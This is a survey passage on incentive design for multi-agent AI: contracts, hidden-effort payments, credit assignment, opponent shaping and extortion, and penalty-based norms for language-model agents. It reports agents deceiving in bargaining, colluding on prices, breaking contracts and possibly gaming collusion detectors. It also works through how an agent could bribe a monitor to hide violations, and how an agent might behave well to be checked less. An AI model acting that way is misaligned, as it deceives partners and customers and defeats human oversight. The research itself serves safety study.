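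How tax policies rank also depends on the measure used to score them. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal tax on the measure weighted towards the poor, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. A planner increases the effect of its designer's choice of measure but doesn't improve that choice. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system's result.

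Language models have since taken over both roles in such simulations. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for 100 simulated people with different backgrounds. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports greater equality without a large loss of productivity. Both are meant for testing human tax policy. *LLM Economist* used a single small model for everyone and assumed that people's skills never change. Neither paper provides much evidence on whether a learned tax could govern groups of AI agents that try to get around it.

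### Binding contracts

Taxes need an authority, but agents with a reliable way to enforce agreements can design their own transfers. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposes a way to do this. Before a game begins, one agent proposes a contract that sets payments between the agents depending on what happens in the game. If all the others accept, the payments become part of the game. Otherwise, they play the original game.

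Christoffersen and colleagues proved that the agents' total payoff is then as high as possible in every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which each agent's plan is its best choice at every point of the game). This is because the other agents will accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as they would be without one, and the proposer keeps whatever is left. The proposer therefore wants the total to be as large as possible, and chooses payments that make everyone prefer the behaviour that produces it.

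The theorem requires that all players can see everything that happens, that the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, and that the payments are certain to be made. It doesn't guarantee a fair division of the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A could propose that B pay A 1.9 whenever both cooperate, and that anyone who defects alone pay the other 4.5. Cooperation is then best for both agents whatever the other does. A gets 4.9 and B gets 1.1, and B accepts because refusing would leave it with 1. The total is 6, the same as under an equal split.

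In experiments with games including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, agents trained with standard learning algorithms also learned good joint behaviour once they could make contracts. The journal version, by Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024), also covers simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared natural resource.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

The condition that everyone can see everything is the hardest to meet. A company that hires an AI service to check its code sees the report, but can't see whether the agent read every file or skimmed a few. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one party bears the burden of effort and another benefits from it but can't observe it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the standard solution, which is to tie payments to outcomes.

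One step of an example from Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows what this costs. Careful work costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time. Careless work is free and succeeds 10% of the time. Success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays b for each success, the agent will be careful when

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b,

that is, when b is at least 1. At b = 1, the principal keeps 0.5 on average and the agent keeps 0.1. If the principal could watch the agent, it could pay 0.8 for careful work and keep 0.6. Hidden effort therefore costs the principal 0.1, which goes to the agent.

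If the principal offers slightly too little, at 0.99, the agent switches to careless work and the principal's average gain falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding a little to each payment to guard against such errors.

They also extended the problem to tasks with many steps. Their method finds the agent's best response to the current contracts, then finds the best contracts given how the agent responds, and repeats. They proved that it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 repetitions for a task of T steps. When they used learned estimates instead of exact calculations, the principal came within 1–2% of the best possible result in small random games.

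A harder test used two agents collecting red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so taking the other agent's coin deprives that agent of a chance at 1. A principal learned to pay the agents to leave each other's coins alone. They reached the same total reward as fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just over 30% of that total. New agents trained from scratch under the learned payment scheme did almost as well. When Ivanov and colleagues paid the agents the same amount of money as a fixed share of the total, the result was much worse, because the fixed share overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others. The principal could see every move in the coin game, so the experiment does not show how well the method copes with several agents whose actions are hidden.

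Hidden effort is already a practical problem with language models. A company selling text generation can secretly run a cheaper model than the one its customer paid for, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal offered an agent a share of the value of its answers to maths problems. The agent privately chose which of two Llama models to use and how much effort to spend. After trying 21 shares over 3,000 rounds, the principal settled on one close to the theoretical best. By then the agent had stopped learning, and one that kept learning might have worked badly whenever the offer was low in order to get a bigger share.

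### What language-model agents do with contracts

Earlier learning agents had to be built for one kind of incentive, but a language model can read a description of any rule, so researchers can compare rules using the same agents. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared rules using six models and four social dilemmas. Without any special rule, every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned before answering.

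The researchers then tried four remedies: repeating the game with the same partner, showing each player its new partner's record, letting players agree on payments, and offering a mediator. The mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does. With the payoffs above, if an agent's partner delegates, the agent earns 3 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, both choices earn the same, so a selfish agent loses nothing by delegating.

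Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repetition dropped sharply when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful players became more common. This pressure usually favours defection, but under the four remedies it increased cooperation. Most models explained their choices at least partly by self-interest. That is encouraging for safety in one respect, since the remedies don't require every company and user to make their agent kind.

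*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports much worse behaviour from agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then had to carry them out over time. The agents got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made gradual concessions, and they left out useful conditions, such as what should happen if circumstances changed. They also broke their contracts when it suited them. Telling them not to, or reminding them that they would meet again, reduced the breaches but often left them with much less value.

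The two results can be reconciled. In *CoopEval*, the payments took effect automatically, so a model only had to recognise that cooperating would now earn it more, whereas in the other study the agents had to choose to keep their word. Language models seem to respond well to changed payoffs and poorly to promises, as the theory predicts for selfish agents.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated their own contract terms, which were then enforced. Two players crossed a small board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the right colour for each step. Reaching the far corner earned 20 points, and every leftover chip earned 5. On some boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed at least one of Red's chips. Red lost 5 points by giving up a chip, while Blue scored nothing without it, so a deal could easily have benefited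 both. The models still did poorly on these boards.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate before the game. In one version, software turned the deal into code that moved the chips automatically. In another, a separate language model acted as judge, reading the whole negotiation at each turn and deciding whether the deal covered the move. In a third, players promised each other some of their final points. Contracts could produce more cooperation than trading alone, but the six models tested were fairly old, and each played only against a copy of itself. Enforcement in the second version can also fail if the judge misreads the negotiation. Wyse and colleagues found their judge highly accurate, but they had not instructed the players to mislead it.

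### Dividing a reward within a team

Agents on the same team have a common goal, but they may still leave the work to one another. Suppose ten agents share a reward equally, and each can do a job that takes effort worth 1 and adds 5 to the team's reward. Doing the job raises an agent's own share by only 0.5, so it stays idle. If all ten stay idle, they get nothing, but if all ten worked, each would gain 4 after subtracting its effort. "Lazy agents" that contribute little and rely on the others are a persistent problem in training teams of language models, according to *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025).

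An alternative is to give each agent a reward equal to the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without it. In the example, that difference is 5, so every agent works. The rule also aligns each agent's interest with the team's. An agent normally can't affect what the team would have achieved without it, so it can raise its reward only by raising the team's result.

But the differences that the agents make don't add up to the total they earn. In Escape Room, neither agent can earn anything alone and together they earn 9, so each makes a difference of 9, and rewarding both for it would take 18. This hardly matters during training, where reward is only a number and a developer can give out as much as it likes. It becomes a problem when companies have to divide real money, because each can truthfully say that the whole amount depended on it.

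The usual compromise is the Shapley value, which gives each agent the difference it makes to the team's total reward, averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined. In Escape Room, the first agent to join adds 0 and the second adds 9, so each gets 4.5. The agent that leaves with 10 would transfer 5.5 to the agent that lost 1 at the lever. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses this game to introduce a method in which self-interested language-model agents estimate their contributions and bargain over transfers.

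*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) argues that under the Shapley value, an agent gets almost nothing for duplicating a teammate's work and doesn't benefit from sabotage. Neither claim holds in general. If two agents each find the same security flaw, worth 9, the Shapley value gives them 4.5 each, although the second added nothing. If the first agent had prevented the second from finding the flaw, it would have received all 9 without reducing the team's total. Rewarding each agent by the difference it makes to the team's result has the opposite fault in this case, because each would have found the flaw without the other and so both get 0. It also rewards an agent for making itself indispensable, for example by writing code that nobody else can follow, which is the behaviour Anderson worries about in research agents.

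Calculating these shares also takes a lot of computation, because every possible combination of agents would need its own run to measure how well it does. A team of ten has 1,024 combinations, and a team of 100 has more than 10³⁰. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore relies mostly on runs the developer needs anyway to estimate what would have happened without an agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) proposes another approximation, based on the Shapley value, and calls the problem of assigning credit precisely during training "largely unresolved".

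### Who the total leaves out

Most of these methods measure success by the players' payoffs. If two neighbouring petrol stations face the payoffs above, where cooperating means charging a high price, a contract that makes a station pay its rival more than 2 for undercutting will keep both prices high and raise the stations' joint profit from 2 to 6. If motorists lose 6 as a result, the stations and motorists together are worse off by 2, but the contract still fully succeeds by the standard of Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem.

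Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which makes human cartels fragile. A contract that runs as code doesn't need a court to enforce it. So the tools that let well-intentioned agents make reliable agreements would also remove one of the main obstacles to collusion, unless whoever runs the enforcement software checks what each contract is for.

Payments could also undermine the oversight of AI systems. Suppose a monitor earns 1 for every violation it reports, and an agent gains 5 from a violation that goes unreported and nothing from one that is caught. If the agent pays the monitor 3 to stay silent, the agent keeps 2 and the monitor gets 3 instead of 1, so both do better than they would with an honest report. Raising the monitor's reward above 5 would make it larger than any bribe the agent could profitably offer, but would also give the monitor a strong reason to report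 violations that never happened.

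## Agents that shape how other agents learn

An agent can change what another agent learns without paying it, because its actions are part of the other's experience. For example, a shopkeeper who refuses credit to late payers teaches customers to pay on time. Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent chooses actions partly for their effect on what other agents learn. The "opponent" can be a rival, a partner or a customer.

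### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, two agents might each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If A and B each cooperate half the time, each earns 2.25 on average. A could raise its average to 2.40 by cooperating only 40% of the time if B stayed the same, so A's training moves it in that direction. B's training does the same, and both end up with 2.04. Each agent could still earn more by cooperating less if the other stayed the same, so training continues until both always defect and earn 1.

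Repeating the game doesn't solve this. Cooperating in a repeated game benefits A only if B responds to it, and before training, B's moves hardly depend on what A did earlier. A therefore learns to defect before B learns to reciprocate.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, known as LOLA, that takes the other agent's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

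V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the learning step it expects the other agent to take next. An ordinary learner with step size η takes the step Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. If each policy has only one setting, LOLA moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

An ordinary learner would use only ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the direct effect of agent 1's policy on its own reward. The rest is the shaping term, in which ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1's reward changes when agent 2's policy changes, and the mixed derivative is how much agent 1's policy alters agent 2's next learning step. Their product is positive when a change in agent 1's policy leads agent 2 to learn something that benefits agent 1.

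In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, A can influence B's learning by copying B's last move. B then gives up at most 2 points by cooperating now, but gains at least 3 from A's cooperation in the next round. If B values the next round nearly as much as this one, its training will favour cooperation, which benefits A. The shaping term therefore pushes A towards tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

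Foerster and colleagues tested the rule with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of ordinary learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it scored −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than ordinary learners paired with each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

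These LOLA agents could read each other's policy settings, which rival companies would rarely share. In a version of the game with red and blue coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour rather than the other agent's. When they had to estimate each other's policies from past moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from picking up coins indiscriminately.

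### When both agents expect the other to give way

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the rule inconsistent for this reason. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, invented a game to show the harm this can do. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Their losses, which they try to keep low, are

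(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer when they push against each other. The first rider's loss changes with x at a rate of 2(x + y) − 2, so ordinary learners stop adjusting at x + y = 1, where their losses add up to 0.

If both riders use LOLA with η = 0.1, the first rider calculates that pushing one unit harder will make the second rider's next step lower y by an extra 0.2. Each unit off y would reduce the first rider's loss by about 2(x + y), so pushing seems to bring an extra benefit of 0.4(x + y). The first rider stops only when 2(x + y) − 2 = 0.4(x + y), which gives x + y = 1.25. The second rider makes the same calculation, so neither gives way and their total loss rises to 0.625. Letcher and colleagues used a fuller version of LOLA, which keeps a term that the original rule drops, and it does even worse, with x + y = 4/3 and a total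 loss of 8/9.

Losses can be much larger in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 to the other, and if they crash, each loses 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 per round, so they crashed in about six rounds out of seven. A LOLA agent that drives straight teaches an ordinary learner to swerve, but this doesn't work against another LOLA agent.

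Letcher and colleagues' remedy weakens the shaping term when it conflicts too strongly with a more cautious rule, or when ordinary learning has nearly settled. An agent using the cautious rule predicts the other agent's next learning step but doesn't try to influence it. With the remedy, the riders' total loss returned to 0, and agents still mostly learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that used only the cautious rule mostly defected there, so cooperation depended on trying to influence the other agent's learning as well as predicting it.

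### Longer foresight and extortion

LOLA accounts for only one update by the other agent and requires a model of how that agent learns. Lu and colleagues removed both limits with M-FOS, a method that treats the other agent's whole course of learning as a larger game. In each turn, the M-FOS agent chooses a policy, the two agents play an episode, and the other agent updates. The M-FOS agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over 100 turns. It doesn't need a formula for how the other agent learns, although in the simplest games it is still given that agent's current policy.

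These are Lu and colleagues' average scores per round in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The ordinary learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between open defection and a strategy close to extortion. M-FOS's win over LOLA is less secure, because it comes from the better of two ways of training M-FOS. With the other, the two agents scored almost the same.

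Extortion has a precise meaning here, which comes from a mathematical discovery that William Press and Freeman Dyson published in 2012. They showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average earnings, whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, for example, A can ensure that

A's average − 1 = 3 × (B's average − 1).

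To do this, A cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only A cooperated, 7/26 after only B cooperated, and 0 after both defected. If B always defects, both earn 1 per round. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average, and earns about 3.73 per round while B earns about 1.91. B can raise its own earnings only by raising A's three times as much. A learner that only tries to earn more will therefore learn to always cooperate, and earn much less than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

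B might defend itself by refusing to cooperate. This lowers B's payoff by about 0.91 per round but lowers A's by 2.73, so if A can still change its policy, B could keep refusing until it does. An ordinary learner can't reason this way because it treats A as fixed. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) extended shaping to longer games, and the shapers again found strategies that resembled extortion.

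### How extortion can turn into cooperation

The two M-FOS agents in the table cooperated only because Lu and colleagues first trained them against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why the order matters. Against ordinary learners, extortion earns more than constant defection, so a shaper learns to extort. But an extortioner rewards the other agent for cooperating more, so when two extortioners meet, they teach each other to cooperate.

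A group of only shapers stayed stuck in mutual defection, because none of them could watch another agent learn and discover that its own behaviour made a difference. In mixed groups of shapers and ordinary learners, the shapers came to cooperate with each other. This also explains why LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked 20 steps ahead tried to extort each other and did badly.

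Meulemans and colleagues also corrected a fault in how M-FOS learns. Suppose an ordinary learner updates its policy after 100 games played in parallel. One action in one game has about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the update changes how the learner plays all 100 games afterwards. M-FOS gave too much weight to the current game and too little to these later effects. With the same neural network, shapers trained by the corrected method cooperated with each other, while those trained by M-FOS defected. The corrected method also doesn't require access to the other agent's policy.

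Shaping can leave its target better off. In a version of the apple-picking game, shapers trained by Meulemans and colleagues got ordinary learners to do more than their share of the river cleaning. The learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because more apples grew and the agents spent less time disabling each other.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to cooperate without a special shaping method. They played half their games against fixed strategies chosen at random and half against another learner. They weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they learned to work out its strategy and adapt during the game. When the researchers told the agents which kind of partner they had, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

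The ability to adapt also made the agents vulnerable. Weis and colleagues froze one agent's weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second learned to extort the first. Language models also adapt to what they read when their weights are fixed, so freezing a model's weights may not protect it from shaping. However, these experiments used small networks and only the prisoner's dilemma.

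### A cheaper rule for reciprocity

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of settings in the policy, which rules it out for large language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in ordinary training. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average prospects at that point. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent that took it. Advantage Alignment instead uses

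A₁ + w × P₁ × A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the action's advantages for the agent and its partner, P₁ is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting more, and w is a weight the developer chooses.

Suppose w is 0.5 and an action leaves the agent 1 worse off and its partner 3 better off. If the past rounds went well for the agent, with P₁ = 2, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and the action becomes more likely. If they went badly, with P₁ = −2, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and the action becomes less likely. The agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

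Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term never pushes agents away from a Nash equilibrium, so the riders at x + y = 1 would stay there. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the rule won't get agents that already always defect to cooperate. In a harvesting game, five copies of a trained agent shared apple bushes with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a standard selfish learner scores 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative.

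### Language models that shape and are shaped

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary training made language models from several families greedy, even when they started out fairly cooperative. They tested copies of a small and now old model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in a prisoner's dilemma where each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The copies averaged 2.96 with Advantage Alignment and 1.0 when the researchers removed its shaping term.

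They also devised a bargaining game over coins. Each round begins with a hidden game of rock-paper-scissors, and the winner values each coin at 10 while the loser values it at 1. The players exchange messages about their hands and then propose a split. Since each wins equally often, they do best over time if they tell the truth and let the winner take everything. The researchers trained a Qwen agent by ordinary methods against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. The Qwen agent learned to demand the coins by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model gave in. Another Qwen agent, trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, learned to cooperate instead.

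The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs with Qwen still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with Olmo 3 failed. Training also requires access to the other agents' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need it.

Language models can also learn to exploit other learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), one copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, acted as the shaper. It played five 20-round episodes against a second copy, the learner, which updated its weights after each episode. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its own weights only after all five episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.10. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.00 each, so the exploited learner would have done far better by defecting every time.

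The same method helped both agents when their interests were closer. In a stag hunt, each agent's average earnings rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried a prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper its highest reward for mutual cooperation. The learner's payoff rules stayed the same, but its average earnings rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Depending on the shaper's goal, the learner therefore earned either almost nothing or nearly three times as much as before.

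*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the remaining need for inside information by training a neural network to act as the learning rule itself. Once trained, the network uses only the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. It ranked first on average in a tournament of five games, ahead of methods with access to the other agent's policy. It also ranked first when agents played copies of themselves, though this was partly because training rewarded the two copies for their average score. Shaping a rival may therefore no longer require access to its code, which is also why *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a case study.

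### Whether to train agents to shape others

One reason to train agents to reciprocate is that the alternatives do badly. In Piche and colleagues' bargaining game, ordinary training produced greedy agents that earned 27.5 per round against each other. Training agents to maximise the total produced cooperators that earned 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against a greedy agent, which earned 50.6. Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against a greedy agent, which earned only 30.0. An agent that reciprocates gives its partners a reason to behave well without a planner or payments.

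Reciprocity can also harm outsiders. For example, a shaper could teach a new seller to join a price-fixing cartel. Two shapers may also each try to make the other yield and both end up worse off, as the LOLA agents did in Chicken, and whether shapers cooperate depends on which partners they trained with. But avoiding shaping methods may not prevent shaping, since Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort through ordinary training with varied partners.

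People also learn from how others treat them, although none of these experiments involved people. If a developer rewarded a shopping assistant for what each customer spent over a year, training could favour being helpful until the customer relied on it and then recommending more expensive products. M-FOS followed the same pattern when it cooperated first and exploited later. A supervisor who checks an agent less often after months of good work is also learning from its behaviour, and an agent trained on rewards over a long enough period might behave well partly to be checked less. These risks are speculative, but they are a reason to be careful about rewarding agents for long-term changes in the people they deal with.

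Developers can get some of the benefit of shaping how other agents learn without building an agent that keeps learning how to influence its partners. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agent was no longer learning when it taught another agent to cooperate, and it did this only by rewarding good treatment and punishing bad. But it scored 44.9 against agents that always cooperated, while they scored 37.1, so it had learned to take some advantage of partners that never retaliate. People who trust an assistant by default may also fail to retaliate.

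## Norms, penalties and institutions for AI agents

An agent that repays good treatment with good and bad with bad protects only itself. It does nothing for a customer whom two sellers overcharge, or for a user who never retaliates. Human groups deal with this partly through people who punish wrongs done to others. For example, a trader may refuse to deal with a firm that cheated a stranger. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) see this third-party punishment as the difference between a norm and ordinary retaliation, which depends on the victim.

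### How human groups keep members in line

Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through a regular pattern of approval and disapproval. Laws are norms that people can state in words, but other norms are hard to state, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. The penalty for breaking a norm may be a court fine or just a neighbour's frown.

Punishing a cheat alone often does the punisher more harm than good. A trader who boycotts a cheat loses a supplier and barely hurts the cheat, but a boycott by every trader can ruin the cheat. To act together, the traders need to agree on what counts as cheating. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, who study law and institutions, described a norm as a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

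Such a classification can work even without police. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medieval Iceland. An official called the law speaker could publicly label an act unlawful, and juries could declare someone an outlaw, but no public officer enforced the judgment. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property.

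Penalties also show people what the rule is. *Punish and Voice* reports that punishment by peers increases cooperation among people when it also signals the norm. Societies differ in how they punish as well as in what they forbid. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the informal rules about how to punish "metanorms". An AI agent entering a new market would have to learn both its norms and its metanorms.

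Leibo and colleagues argue that societies can work without shared goals if they have accepted ways of settling conflicts. This approach suits AI agents because agents that work for rival companies will have different goals even if each obeys its principal perfectly. But norms can support almost any behaviour. In a cartel, for example, the norm may be to punish members who cut prices, which makes customers pay more.

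### Agents that learn norms from penalties

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learned what their group disapproved of. Each agent had a classifier, a small network trained on a public record of every penalty to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. An agent earned a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and lost twice as much for punishing anything else.

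In one game, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so all the agents gained if they planted the same colour. But half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half got twice as much from green, and all of them preferred eating to planting. An agent could freeze another with a beam, and a target hit again soon afterwards lost 10 points.

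Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers planted more than half the field with one colour on average. They also earned more than ordinary learners, even counting the reward they lost to penalties. They used the beam about as often as ordinary learners, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour.

However, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early and punish those who didn't, the classifiers learned to support blue. A norm can therefore be stable and well enforced while being bad for everyone.

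In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from the penalties they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. Learning from a public record could suit rival companies because they would need to share only penalties, not their agents' rewards or policies. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a database of drivers' honks that self-driving cars could use to learn local customs.

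The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks a rule, the agents see no more penalties and may forget it. *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a review of methods for discovering norms, describes a related problem. An observer who sees no enforcement can't tell whether an action is rare because the group forbids it or because nobody has a reason to do it.

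Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to enforce rules. Eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous one, berries became worth only 1 point to it. The delay made it hard for agents to learn what had harmed them.

In some groups, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. Any agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others. Normally, an agent that punished another lost 20 points and its target lost 35, but if the target was marked, the punisher gained 15 points instead. Punishing a marked agent therefore lowered the pair's combined score by 20 points. Groups still did better with the taboo than without it, because the punishment came much sooner after the mistake than the effects of the poison did.

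The agents did better still when the researchers also banned a harmless berry. Recognising and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so the pointless rule gave agents more practice at enforcement. More reliable enforcement then helped other agents learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

The researchers chose the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would find useful rules by themselves. It also used agents that began with no knowledge. Language models are trained on a lot of text about rules and penalties, so they may not need practice with them, in which case a pointless rule might only waste effort.

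### From shared fisheries to fines

Agents can know a rule without acting on it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which language-model agents share a limited resource. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which double to 50, and the agents empty the lake the following month.

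Only the largest models sustained a resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was essential to success. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version in which the instructions gave a sustainable amount to take and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Agents then don't have to calculate that amount, but a selfish agent still gains by taking extra. In more recent work, such as *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents can change their own rules.

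*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties work better than instructions. Two firms sold the same two products in a simulated market. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. In the earlier study this experiment was based on, firms often split the market, with each dominating one product.

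The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the firms' public output for signs of collusion and applied a published set of penalties. An offender first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Every round, the firms received notices about their status and how to recover it, and good behaviour could reduce later fines.

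Each condition had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with themselves or one another. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and dominated their products, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
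| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Penalties lowered the score for every combination of models.

The table may overstate the improvement, because the program looked for the same signs of collusion that the researchers used in their score. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs while keeping some of the benefits of collusion in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. The firms with penalties also received regular feedback, which may explain part of the improvement.

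Most firms still broke the rules at some point despite the penalties. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Average total profit fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, but the drop includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers would have saved. The market was also simpler than most real ones because it had only two firms, and they couldn't talk to each other.

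### How large a penalty must be

The test was built on a simple condition for deterrence. If breaking a rule brings a gain G, the chance of detection is p and the penalty is S, a selfish agent obeys when

pS > G.

For example, if the gain G is 10 and the chance p of being caught is 20%, an agent facing a penalty of 50 loses 10 on average, so the penalty has to be above 50 to deter it. If p is only 10%, the penalty has to be above 100. If p is 20% and the authorities also take back the gain, a fine above 40 is enough, because an offender who is caught then loses more than 50 in total.

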